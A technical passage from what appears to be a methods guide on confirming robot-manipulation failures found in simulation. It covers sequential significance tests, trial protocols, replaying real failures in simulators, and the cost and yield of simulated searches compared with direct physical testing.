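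The final test must exclude the first-round results because selection inflates them, just as it inflates the results of a search's original rollouts. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving robot policies, gives an example from simulation. One saved version of a policy had a recorded success rate of 48%, and another, chosen because it had the best observed rate, had 53%. On fresh random seeds, both succeeded 46% of the time.

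### Stopping early

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance, so it doesn't allow an engineer to stop early, even if the arm has dropped the first eight tapered mugs and no ordinary ones. Checking after every few trials and stopping at the first p-value below the limit raises the chance of a false positive. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* measured this effect by simulating comparisons between equally good policies, with a McNemar test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. The result was a false improvement 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

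Sequential tests allow repeated checks by setting a stricter standard at each one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced one called STEP for outcomes that are either success or failure. The user first fixes the permitted error and the largest number of trials, $N_{\max}$. For each number of trials up to $N_{\max}$, a program works out which pairs of counts are extreme enough to justify stopping. It spreads the permitted error evenly over all the steps so that the total error stays within the permitted amount. If the trials run out before the counts are extreme enough, the result is "undecided", which is not evidence that the two rates are equal.

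STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. One of its hardware experiments closely resembles a test of a candidate failure. One policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded 80% of the time with a familiar towel and mug, and 28% of the time with an unfamiliar towel and a taller mug. The team had run 50 trials of each, but STEP would have stopped after 8 to 13, depending on $N_{\max}$. STEP saved no trials on a subtler change, in which distracting objects were on the counter more often. Another policy's success rate was then 59% instead of 68%, and the test was still undecided after 100 trials of each condition.

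Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to graded outcomes, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence that can be calculated by hand. For failures, let $f$ be 1 if a trial fails and 0 if it succeeds. The evidence starts at $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of trials it becomes

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left(1+\xi\,(f_{\text{candidate}}-f_{\text{control}})\right)$$

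where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that works like the size of a bet. With $\xi = 0.8$, a pair in which only the candidate fails multiplies the evidence by 1.8, and a pair in which only the control fails multiplies it by 0.2. If the candidate fails no more often than the control, the average factor is at most 1, so the bet doesn't pay. The chance that the evidence ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however often the engineer looks. For an error of 2.5%, the engineer can stop as soon as the evidence reaches 40. N-SCORE also adjusts $\xi$ as results come in, using only earlier pairs.

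On five hardware tasks from the TRI study, N-SCORE with graded scores needed 286 trials and STEP with plain successes and failures needed 376, compared with 500 in the original fixed plan. In simulation, graded scores cut the number of trials by 70%. Using graded scores for a candidate failure changes the claim, however, because a graded test can find a difference even when the failure rates are equal. This can happen if the arm drops the tapered mug earlier in the task than the ordinary one, but no more often.

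*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) handles many comparisons at once by combining sequential testing with a more flexible version of Holm's method. When one comparison is settled, its share of the permitted error passes to those still undecided. Comparisons with the largest shares get priority for robot time. *AnyRank* needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction. It can also use simulated results to decide how to divide the error at the start. As long as the user fixes this division before the first trial, a bad simulator increases the number of trials needed but doesn't invalidate the conclusion. Simulated failure rates from a search could also be used to set the division.

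All three methods were designed to compare policies, not to confirm scenarios. The spill experiment shows that their mathematics also works for confirming scenarios, since it needs only two series of outcomes, but the reduction in trials may not carry over. *AnyRank*, for example, gains efficiency by ranking every policy against every other, whereas each candidate scenario needs to be compared only with its own control.

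### Running the trials so that the numbers mean something

Every test above assumes that the candidate and the control differ only in what the search changed, so the choice of control determines what a confirmation means. If the control is an ordinary mug in the middle of the table, a difference could come from the taper, the weight or the position. Using a straight mug with the same weight and position as the candidate leaves the taper as the likely cause.

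Laboratory conditions change in ways people don't notice. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of eight from the same starting positions after someone reorganized the lab. Chance would produce a drop like this about once in 500 times. An engineer who tested the ordinary mug before such a change and the tapered mug after it would mistakenly blame the taper for the drop.

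Alternating the two scenarios prevents this. In the TRI study, the evaluators set up one starting condition, ran every policy from it in random order, and then moved on to the next. For a candidate failure, the engineer can draw a small random offset for the mug's position, use it for one candidate trial and one control trial, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. A few trials of an unrelated, familiar task at the start and end of each day help reveal drift that affects both scenarios.

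Blinding is harder here than in a comparison of policies. The TRI evaluators didn't know which policy was running, but anyone can see which mug is tapered. The engineer can still have someone who doesn't know which mug is supposed to fail score the trials, or use a sensor, such as a scale under the shelf. When the candidate is a reworded instruction, the scorer can judge a video without sound or text.

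A precise failure criterion also matters. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two of them counted this as a failure and the third as a success. They recommend that one person write the criterion and another apply it, which exposes gaps in the wording. In the TRI study, a second group re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical rollouts and disagreed with the recorded outcome in 2.3% of cases. Scoring errors at that rate would barely change a result of 31 failures in 40 trials, but one such error could overturn a claim based on a single failure.

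The tests also assume that trials are independent, and physical trials often are not. The shirt-folding policy always succeeded from three of its five starting positions and mostly failed from another. Repeating one position 20 times would have measured the position more than the policy. Trials within one session also share a camera angle, a calibration and the state of the finger pads. If $m$ trials in a session have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials carry only as much information as

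$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Forty trials in four sessions of ten, with a correlation of just 0.1, are worth about 21. Alternation cancels much of this in a comparison with a control, because a bad session affects both scenarios. It does nothing for a threshold claim, which has no control.

When sessions differ a lot, the engineer can treat each session as a unit. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, treats each task as a unit because the three versions of a task tend to have similar outcomes. It swaps the two agents' labels on whole tasks and checks how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The engineer could swap the "candidate" and "control" labels on whole sessions in the same way. With $k$ sessions, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^k$, so this takes at least six sessions, however many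 trials each contains.

Trials with one printed mug are evidence only about that mug, even if every trial gives the same result. To claim that the robot has trouble with tapered mugs in general, the engineer needs to test several of them, and the sample size for that claim is the number of mugs, not the number of trials.

### A protocol and a worked record

1. Before the first trial, write down the claim, the failure criterion, the control, the test, the permitted error and the largest number of trials. If there are several candidates, divide the error among them.
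2. List the reasons for which a trial will be void, such as a power cut or a misplaced object. A void trial voids its pair, and the operator has to declare it without regard to the outcome.
3. Check the camera view, the lighting, the arm's calibration and the finger pads against reference values.
4. Draw a random position offset, and toss a coin for the order of the candidate and the control.
5. Set up each scene with an image overlay, run the policy once, and save the video and the robot's log.
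6. Let someone who doesn't know the prediction score the outcome and the stage of any failure.
7. Update the evidence after each pair, and stop only when the written rule says so.
8. Repeat the checks from step 3 at the end of each session. If something has moved, void the pairs since the last good check.
9. Have a second person re-score a quarter of the videos.
10. Report all counts, including void pairs and candidates that the trials did not confirm.

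For the tapered mug, an invented record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm fails more often with the tapered 450-gram mug than with a straight one of the same weight in the same place |
| Failure criterion | The mug is not standing on the shelf 60 seconds after the start |
| Test | Evidence formula with $\xi = 0.8$, error of 2.5%, stop at 40 |
| Limit | 30 pairs |
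| Sessions | Two, on different days |
| Void pairs | One, because the operator had left a cable in the arm's path |
| Checks | Camera moved by less than 2 pixels, brightness changed by less than 5% |
| Re-scoring | 6 of 22 videos, no disagreements |

The valid pairs came out as follows:

| Pair | Tapered mug | Straight mug | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | succeeded | 1.8 |
| 2 | failed | succeeded | 3.2 |
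| 3 | succeeded | succeeded | 3.2 |
| 4 | failed | succeeded | 5.8 |
| 5 | failed | failed | 5.8 |
| 6 | failed | succeeded | 10.5 |
| 7 | succeeded | succeeded | 10.5 |
| 8 | failed | succeeded | 18.9 |
| 9 | failed | succeeded | 34.0 |
| 10 | succeeded | succeeded | 34.0 |
| 11 | failed | succeeded | 61.2 |

The evidence passed 40 after the eleventh pair, so the engineer stopped and recorded a confirmed failure. The arm had dropped the tapered mug in eight of 11 trials and the straight mug in one of 11.

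The observed 73% probably overstates the true failure rate, because the rule tends to stop the trials just after a run of failures. The exact intervals don't apply, since they assume a fixed number of trials. To estimate the rate, the engineer ran another 20 trials with the tapered mug, a number set in advance, and counted 14 failures, or 70%, with an interval of 46% to 88%. If the evidence had still been below 40 after 30 pairs, the engineer would have recorded the counts and marked the candidate as undecided rather than as a false alarm.

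## Replaying real failures in simulation and finding what it misses

Physical trials like those with the tapered mug test only the failures that a search has returned. If the real robot has a weakness that the simulator doesn't reproduce, the policy succeeds in simulation and the search never returns that scenario. To find such weaknesses, an engineer has to collect failures from the real robot, rebuild them in simulation, and count how many recur.

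### What the reverse test measures

Suppose a robot has 50 distinct weaknesses and the simulator shares ten of them. A search in simulation that finds exactly those ten has a reproduction rate of 100% but misses the other 40. Running the search for longer won't find them, because they don't occur in the simulator.

The missing number is $h$, the share of real failures that also occur in simulation, which already appeared in the formula for video models. In Hickok's matched layouts it was 61%, because the policy succeeded in simulation in 57 of the 146 cases where it failed on the real robot. $h$ alone is easy to inflate, because a simulator in which the policy always fails recreates every real failure. The engineer therefore also has to rebuild some real successes in simulation and measure $f$, the share that fail there.

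Chance affects replays as much as it affects a search for failures. If a policy fails 10% of the time in every scene, both on the robot and in a perfect simulator, only about a tenth of the logged failures will recur when each is simulated once. Before rebuilding a failure in simulation, the engineer should set up the real scene again and run it about ten more times. If the robot fails no more often than usual, there is no particular weakness for the simulator to recreate.

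Accident investigators use the same approach. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) describes the ExoMars lander, which crashed in October 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators recreated the conditions in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too. The simulator could have exposed the fault before the flight if someone had tried those conditions.

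### Rebuilding a logged failure

Suppose the real arm drops a ceramic mug on the way to the shelf, then drops it again in six of the next ten attempts. The engineer can investigate this in four steps.

1. Log the rollout. The log should contain the images exactly as the policy received them, the joint readings and the commands, all with timestamps. It should also contain the instruction, the policy's weights and random seed, the objects' starting positions, and all configuration files.
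2. Rebuild the scene as it was before the arm moved, using measured values wherever possible.
3. Replay the recorded commands. The simulated arm should follow the real arm's logged path, and the mug should fall at about the same point.
4. Let the policy control the simulated arm for about 20 rollouts with new seeds.

Gaps in the log can make the second step impossible. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation* (2017), Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues tried to reproduce old bugs in an outdoor robot's software. They often couldn't restore the faulty version because the developers hadn't kept the configuration files or every version of each module. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of seven policies on low-cost arms, would be good material for measuring $h$ because its public data include the policies, along with video, joint states and commands for 1,739 failed rollouts.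 But the operators didn't record where the objects started, so anyone rebuilding the scenes would have to estimate the positions from the first images.

Comparing the third and fourth steps helps locate the error:

| Recorded commands | Policy in control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mug falls | Mug usually falls | The simulator recreates the failure, provided it happens at the same stage |
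| Mug falls | Mug rarely falls | The simulated contact is good enough, but the images or the timing differ from the real ones |
| Mug stays in the gripper | Mug usually falls | The policy fails in simulation for a different reason |
| Mug stays in the gripper | Mug rarely falls | The simulated contact or arm motion is wrong, or the scene lacks something important |

A small error in the mug's starting position can change the outcome of a replay, so the engineer should also replay several successful rollouts. If the mug falls in those too, the replay is too inaccurate to reveal anything about the failure.

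The engineer can also run a check without a simulator by giving the logged images to the policy with the original seed and comparing its output with the commands that reached the arm. If the two differ, or if the commands arrived late, the fault lies somewhere between the policy and the motors.

### Fitting unknown parameters

Some properties, such as the friction of a worn finger pad, remain uncertain even after careful measurement. Adjusting them until the simulated mug falls can hide the real cause, because an engineer who is free to choose the friction coefficient can recreate almost any drop. Even if a snagged cable jerked the real arm, a low enough coefficient will make the simulated mug slip.

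A fairer method uses one set of values, $\phi$, for all rollouts with the same mug and gripper. The engineer divides the logged rollouts into two groups, A and B, and chooses the $\phi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in A}\Big[y_i\log p_i(\phi)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_i(\phi)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the robot failed in rollout $i$ and 0 if it succeeded, and $p_i(\phi)$ is the policy's simulated failure rate in the rebuilt scene. Group A has to include successes. With failures alone, the best fit could be a friction of zero, at which the arm drops everything.

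The engineer then keeps $\phi$ fixed and measures $h$ and $f$ on group B. Rollouts from one session aren't independent, so each session should go entirely into one group.

Fitting each failure separately still helps diagnose the cause. If reproducing one drop requires a friction coefficient of 0.15 and reproducing another drop of the same dry mug requires 0.45, low friction probably didn't cause both.

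### Whether existing systems recreate the failures

Two recent systems automatically rebuild real failures to generate training data. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) works with robots that plan using skill effect models, which are networks that predict how a skill such as pushing or lifting will change the relations between objects. For example, a model might predict whether a capsule will still be inside a cup after the robot moves the cup. If the observed relations differ from the prediction, the robot stores a 3D point cloud of the scene, the relations before and after, and the skill it used.

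The system then builds a rough simulated copy of the scene. It represents objects as simple shapes, such as boxes, sized to each object's bounding box and given preset friction and center of mass. It runs the same skill in this copy. If the simulated relations match the real ones, the system attributes the failure to the network's prediction and generates more training data around it. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to a gap between simulation and reality.

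Failures with such a gap are the ones a simulated search would miss, but Huang and colleagues leave correcting them to other methods. Their main results measure how much the extra training helped, not how many real failures the simulator recreated. Recreating a high share of those failures would also be less impressive here than for a policy that grips a mug, because a box can stand in for a cup when only its contents matter.

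*F4R* rebuilds the failures of a learned policy. A language model, GPT-5.5, examines selected frames from two cameras for the earliest visible cause of each failure. In 80 failed rollouts, it identified the same stage and cause as human annotators 69 times on the first attempt and 74 times within two attempts. The other six all involved a slight shift in camera viewpoint or a change in lighting, which a reference image would help reveal.

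The robot then scans the objects with its wrist camera, and the software places copies of them in a reconstruction of the workspace. The diagnosis determines which properties the system varies around the rebuilt scene. To check the result, the system runs the original policy there and accepts the reconstruction if the policy succeeds at most 70% of the time. After three rejections, it stops using the diagnosis and varies the scene broadly.

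This check is too lenient to show that a failure has recurred. On the real robot, the original policy succeeded in 50% to 70% of ordinary attempts, depending on the task, and in 26% of attempts under the failure conditions. A simulation that accurately reproduced the ordinary scenes but none of the causes of failure could therefore pass. A stricter check would require the policy to fail clearly more often in the rebuilt failure scene than in a rebuilt ordinary one.

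*F4R* doesn't report how many reconstructions passed even the lenient check. There is indirect evidence that they captured something relevant, because training in scenes built around the diagnosed failures raised real-world success under the failure conditions to 72 of 80 attempts, compared with 62 of 80 for a similar method that varied scenes broadly. But this doesn't show whether the simulator recreated most of the failures or only a few useful ones, so neither system provides a value for $h$.

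### Correcting a simulated handover

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) shows in more detail how real failures can improve a simulator. The study tested a robot that picks up an object and hands it to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on it. The researchers ran the robot's real control software in a simulator, then had ten volunteers each do ten handovers with the physical robot.

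| | First simulation | Robot with volunteers | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Successful | 80% | 88% | 87.8% |
| Robot dropped the object | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Sensors missed the person's pull | none | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Sensors misjudged the hand's location | none | 3.1% | 4.2% |

The first simulation's success rate was only eight points below the real robot's, but the two mostly failed in different ways. All 20 of the simulation's failures were drops, whereas ten of the robot's 12 were sensing errors. In a separate test of grasping and carrying, the real robot dropped the object in 3 of 100 attempts. A search for failures in the first simulator would have returned many drops that rarely happen on the real robot and none of the sensing errors.

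Webster and colleagues used logs and video to find the cause of each real failure, then made three corrections to the simulation. They replaced placeholder values for the objects' mass and materials and for the limits of the robot's joints, which reduced the drops. The simulated people always pulled with at least five newtons, but some volunteers pulled more gently, so the researchers lowered the minimum to one newton by trial and error. The real motion tracker sometimes lost the object and reported it in the wrong place, so they added this error to 3.1% of the simulated tracker's readings.

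The close match in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the same 100 handovers to correct the simulator and to check it. They acknowledge that the match in overall success somewhat overstates the simulator's accuracy. A second group of volunteers would have provided an independent test.

The corrected simulation also exposed a new problem when the control program crashed in one of the 500 runs because it couldn't connect to the motion planner. This may have happened only because the simulation overloaded the computer, but 100 handovers on the robot without a crash are too few to rule out such a rare fault.

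### Four reasons why a search misses a failure

Finding out why a search missed a failure shows what to change:

| Reason | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator doesn't model the effect | A worn finger pad lets the mug slip | The physics, or the choice of what to test on the robot |
| The simulation leaves out part of the robot's system | A camera image arrives late | The simulated sensors and communication |
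| The search never tries the scenario | The mug lies on its side | The range of scenarios |
| The failure criterion doesn't count the outcome | The arm slams the mug onto the shelf | The criterion |

**Effects the simulator doesn't model.** None of the seven policies in *ArmnetBench v0.1* pushed a cable into a holder in a total of 210 attempts. A search couldn't set up this task in a simulator without flexible cables. *F4R* assumes rigid objects and lists transparent, reflective and thin objects as hard to reconstruct. Huang and colleagues mention that real arms flex and that their drive belts stretch over time.

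Objects also wear out. During the tests for *ArmnetBench v0.1*, a carton and the velcro for the cable tasks deteriorated, which may have changed how hard the tasks were. None of these studies measured how many failures such effects cause, and none has figures for hot motors or for backlash, the play between a motor's gears. The familiar task that an engineer repeats to detect drift can also reveal wear, if performance recovers after the engineer replaces the finger pads.

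**Missing parts of the robot's system.** Simulated cameras usually stay where the engineer put them, but in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, the front camera at one of the three workstations was misaligned for six of the seven policies. A wrist camera at another workstation was slightly blurry for the same six. MolmoAct2, the only policy run with both cameras in order, still came sixth overall. Its rank doesn't show that the camera faults were harmless, because the policies differed in many other ways.

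A fair test would run the same policy with the camera in different places. *ARGUS* (2026) did this with five camera positions, using the same ten arrangements of objects for each. One method, KYC, unfolded a towel in eight of ten attempts from two of the positions but in only one of ten from another. The ARGUS method, designed for shifting views, succeeded in seven to nine of ten attempts from every position. The viewpoints were clearly different, so a slight drift could have a much smaller effect.

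Sensors can also fail completely. *Avis* (2021) studied two widely used drone control programs and found that sensor bugs made up 20% of reported bugs but 40% of those that crashed the drone. The developers had tested the code that handles sensor failures in isolation, but not comprehensively across environments. A search for manipulation failures has the same gap if its simulated cameras never drop a frame. The engineer can add delays and missing frames from the robot's logs to simulated rollouts.

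**Scenarios outside the search.** The simulator could represent the volunteers' gentle pulls, but the tests never included them. Webster and colleagues also had a rule limiting the robot's speed within ten centimeters of a person. The rule applied in 90 of the 100 physical handovers but in none of the 500 simulated ones, because the simulated robot and person never came that close. The simulated tests therefore could not have revealed a violation of the rule.

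A search can also miss failures that depend on the robot's settings. Timperley and colleagues examined 228 bugs in ArduPilot, a control program for drones and other vehicles. They found that 81 (36%) appeared only with particular settings, and 22 (10%) depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing the plane to launch it. A search that varies mugs and lamps but always uses the same gripper force could miss similar failures.

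Simulated tests can miss failures that their criteria don't count. The first automatic check in the handover study looked only at whether the robot let go once its sensors gave the right readings, so it missed objects that fell earlier. Webster and colleagues discovered the drops by watching the simulation. Another check tested whether the robot always handed the object to a person who was ready, but it used the robot's own sensors to judge readiness. It found no violations in 446 simulated handovers, whereas people watching the real robot found ten in 98.

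Sotiropoulos and colleagues' simulator setup initially detected only collisions, but the bugs they studied caused 13 kinds of failure, including turning on the spot forever and reporting a blocked path after reaching the destination. Of 228 ArduPilot bugs, only six crashed the program or were likely to, while 205 changed the vehicle's behavior in other ways. A search that counted only program crashes would have missed nearly all of these bugs.

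### What older bug studies found

The two bug studies also estimated how many known faults a simulator could reproduce. Sotiropoulos and colleagues found 33 bug fixes among nearly 400 changes to the outdoor robot's navigation software. They reproduced 11 of the bugs in a deliberately simple simulator that didn't model wheel slip. They judged another 21 reproducible in theory, including ten memory leaks and four bugs in a function that no longer existed. The remaining bug involved mechanical vibration while the robot turned on the spot. In total, they judged 32 of the 33 bugs (97%) reproducible in simulation, but they reproduced only a third.

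In ArduPilot, 218 of the 228 bugs (96%) didn't need physical hardware. Timperley and colleagues reached this figure mostly by reading the code and the developers' comments, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. They couldn't always tell whether a bug was first found in simulation or in flight. They also note that simple bugs may be overrepresented because they are easier to report and fix.

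Comparing separate simulated and field tests avoids some of these problems. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues tested a farm robot called Oz in simulation and compared the results with industrial field tests. Although its physics were simple, the simulation revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including one that had caused most of the failures there. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, it also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, and the manufacturer confirmed that problem. But the simulation could produce failures that would not occur in reality.

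These shares would probably be lower for learned policies. The bugs were mistakes in hand-written code, which runs unchanged in simulation. A missing line of code can cause a failure even if the simulated ground is unrealistic. A learned policy's mistakes often depend on what the camera shows and how the fingers touch an object, which simulators are more likely to get wrong.

### Keeping a log of missed failures

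An engineer can turn these comparisons into a routine by keeping a log of real failures and what happened to each in simulation. A few entries might look like this (all invented):

| Real failure | Repeats on the robot | Recorded commands replayed | Policy in simulation | Reason missed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet mug slips | 7 of 10 failed | Mug stays in the gripper | 1 of 20 failed | Effect not modeled | Add wet mugs, with friction from a pull test |
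| Gripper closes too late | 5 of 10 failed | Gripper misses the mug | 2 of 20 failed | System left out | Add the delays from the robot's log |
| Arm can't pick up a mug lying on its side | 9 of 10 failed | Gripper misses the mug | 17 of 20 failed | Outside the search | Let the search tip objects over |
| Arm slams the mug onto the shelf | 6 of 10 failed | Mug hits the shelf hard | 0 of 20 by the old criterion, 12 of 20 by a new one | Criterion | Add a limit on impact speed |

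The simulator can recreate the last two failures, although the search never found them. Such cases are worth counting separately. Suppose 26 of 40 logged failures recur when the engineer rebuilds them in simulation, but the search had found only ten of those 26. Better physics, images or simulated sensors could help with the 14 that don't recur. The 16 that recur but were missed by the search need a wider search or a better criterion. With 40 failures, the 95% confidence interval for $h$ is 48% to 79%, so small changes from month to month mean little.

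The log should include every failure from a given period or a random sample of them. If the engineer rebuilds only the failures that are easy to simulate, $h$ will be too high. As with fitted parameters, the engineer should measure $h$ only on failures that haven't guided a change to the simulator. Failures that have guided a change, along with rebuilt successes, are still useful for checking that a later change hasn't undone an earlier one.

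Engineers can also start new searches from logged rollouts. Khatiri (2023) replicated a real drone flight in simulation, then slightly changed its conditions and found unstable behavior and crashes. With a robot arm, the engineer could start from a rollout in which the simulated and real mugs moved the same way, then vary the scene. The search would begin where the simulator is known to be accurate, though the simulator could become less accurate as the scene changes.

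Some effects, such as a cable catching on the arm, will remain too difficult to model. The engineer can test for these on the physical robot with each new version of the policy.

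## What a simulated search is worth

An engineer can spend robot time testing candidate failures from a simulated search or running ordinary trials, which also reveal failures that the simulator can't produce. The number of failures found in simulation is a poor guide to dividing that time, because it grows with computing power and includes the simulator's own errors. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, more than a quarter of LingBot-VA's simulated failures contained a contact artifact. A better measure is yield, the number of distinct confirmed failures per unit of cost.

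### The cost of one confirmed failure

Let $s$ be the simulation cost per candidate, $n$ the number of physical trials per candidate, $t$ the cost of a trial and $r$ the reproduction rate. A confirmed failure from a search then costs

$$C_{\text{search}} = \frac{s + n\,t}{r}$$

Dividing by the reproduction rate $r$ adds the cost of the candidates that didn't reproduce. When $r$ is 10%, there are nine of these for every one that did.

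The alternative is to run ordinary trials until the robot fails. A failure that occurs in a share $p$ of ordinary trials takes $1/p$ trials to appear on average, plus $n$ to confirm:

$$C_{\text{direct}} = \left(\frac{1}{p} + n\right)t$$

If simulation costs nothing, the search is cheaper when $r$ is above $np/(1+np)$. With five trials per candidate, this gives:

| Share of ordinary trials with the failure | Direct testing | Search at a 10% reproduction rate | Break-even reproduction rate |
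|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,005 trials | 50 trials | 0.5% |
| 10% | 15 trials | 50 trials | 33% |
| 65% | 6.5 trials | 50 trials | 76% |

For the rare failure, the simulated search would take as many trials as direct testing if only one candidate in 200 were real. For a failure that occurs in one trial in ten, the search takes more than three times as many trials as direct testing.

The last row uses the base failure rate from Hickok's test of five policies. That rate isn't unusually high, since 69% of the policy rollouts in *ArmnetBench v0.1* failed. When policies fail this often, ordinary trials produce failures quickly, so even a reproduction rate of 90%, as in Hickok's matched layouts, would save only about one trial per confirmed failure.

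Five trials are often too few to confirm anything. With 13 trials of the candidate and 13 of a control, the break-even rate for the rare failure rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. On the other hand, the formula for direct testing assumes that every failure seen on the robot will recur, but some are bad luck. If only half of them recur, direct testing takes twice as many trials.

Dropping weak candidates early means a search needs far fewer trials. In the earlier example of 50 candidates, testing in two rounds took about 88 trials per confirmed failure, compared with about 310 for testing every candidate at the strict level.

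Direct testing can be more efficient too. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the most informative setup for the next physical trial. The study varied the object's position, the table height and the camera's viewpoint across three tasks, in 2,331 physical trials. On a budget of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 compared with random testing. A similar proportional saving would cut the 1,000 trials for the rare failure to between 600 and 800, still far more than 50. But the method was designed to map performance, and one designed to find failures might save more.

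### Adding simulation, reconstruction and staff

Simulated rollouts cost very little. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran 200 rollouts of a pick-and-place task in 38 minutes on rented graphics cards, for $3.49. At that price, a search of 5,000 rollouts, plus 280 to re-run its 14 candidates, would cost $92. If seven candidates survive the re-runs, the search would cost $13 per surviving candidate. *ROBOGATE*'s 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

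Setting up the simulation takes more effort. Kshirsagar and Rypkema had to work around undocumented software requirements and file formats that had changed between training and testing. They also found that in five of the 200 scenarios the box started directly above its goal, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Reconstructing a scene with Jain and colleagues' method takes little human work, but checking the result takes longer.

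*RoboDojo* completed 180 physical trials in 202 minutes, or 67 seconds per trial including the reset. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, one operator supervised three workstations and, by the team's retrospective estimate, spent roughly ten seconds per rollout on resetting and scoring. Testing a candidate takes longer because the engineer has to match the physical scene to the simulation.

Some failures also take more time, cause more wear or require more human help than others. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint travel and human interventions for every attempt by a low-cost arm that practiced without scheduled resets. People had to help more under one of the two rules for choosing the next attempt, mostly because the arm had knocked cubes out of reach. An engineer can keep the same kind of record for candidate trials, using joint travel as a rough measure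 of wear.

The following invented prices, with staff time at $60 an hour, show how these costs can change the comparison for the rare failure:

| Cost | Search, per candidate | Direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| Building the simulation (40 hours, shared by 50 candidates) | $48 | |
| Simulated rollouts | $13 | |
| Making the object and matching the scene (1 hour) | $60 | |
| Ordinary trials until the failure appears (1,000 of 1 minute) | | $1,000 |
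| Confirming trials (5 of 3 minutes) | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $136 | $1,015 |
| Per confirmed failure, at a 10% reproduction rate | $1,360 | $1,015 |

The search now costs a third more than direct testing, although it needs only a twentieth of the trials. Its break-even reproduction rate is 13% instead of 0.5%. Computing accounts for less than a tenth of the cost, so a faster simulator would barely help. Testing candidates that need no new object, such as reworded instructions, would help more. Their break-even rate is about 7%.

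The thousand ordinary trials also give a good estimate of the base failure rate and reveal the more common failures. But they occupy the robot for about 17 hours, while the search's 50 trials take two and a half. And if the rare failure is pouring hot tea on someone's hand, waiting for it to happen is unacceptable. A search lets the engineer prepare a trial with dyed water instead.

### Counting distinct, serious and new failures

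If the robot drops ten tapered mugs that differ by only a few grams, the search has found one failure. To decide whether two confirmed failures are the same, the engineer can simulate scenarios between them. If the policy fails throughout, they probably belong to the same failure region. A stronger test is to repair the policy for one failure and see whether the other goes away too, although retraining can also improve a policy in general.

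Failures also differ in severity, and some were known before the search. A search gets no credit for discovering that MolmoAct2 can't put four objects in a bin if it had never done so in ordinary trials. With total cost $C$ and a severity weight $w_j$ for each failure, the refined yield is

$$\text{yield} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j} w_j$$

where the sum covers only failures that are distinct, confirmed and new. The weights are a matter of judgment. If a dropped plastic cup counts as 1 and a burn as 100, a single burn will outweigh everything else, so the engineer should fix the weights before the search and also report the plain count.

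Yield doesn't tell anyone how often the robot will fail in use. A search that confirms ten failures may have found ten situations that nobody will ever encounter, while another that confirms two may have found daily problems. Estimating frequency requires knowing how likely the search was to pick each scenario. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, give the standard formula, known as importance sampling:

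$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} F_i\,\frac{u_i}{q_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of physical trials, $F_i$ is 1 if the robot fails in trial $i$ and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is the probability of that trial's scenario in ordinary use, and $q_i$ is its probability in the test. If the test picks heavy mugs 50 times as often as they occur in a kitchen, each failure with a heavy mug counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Many searches can't supply $q_i$, because they choose each scenario based on earlier results and keep only those in which the robot fails.

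### Estimating average performance with SureSim

Simulation can also reduce the number of trials needed to measure how well a policy performs on average. Badithela and colleagues developed a method for this called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many inexpensive predictions with a few real measurements. The engineer defines a set of scenarios, simulates a large number $N$ of them, and runs a random selection of $n$ both in simulation and on the robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between the paired results:

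$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f_j\right)$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ a real one.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenarios. In 20 paired scenarios, it succeeds 15 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot. The average difference is −15 percentage points, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 70% − 15% = 55%. The robot trials alone would have given 60%. The combined estimate is lower because the 20 paired scenarios were slightly easier than average, at least in simulation.

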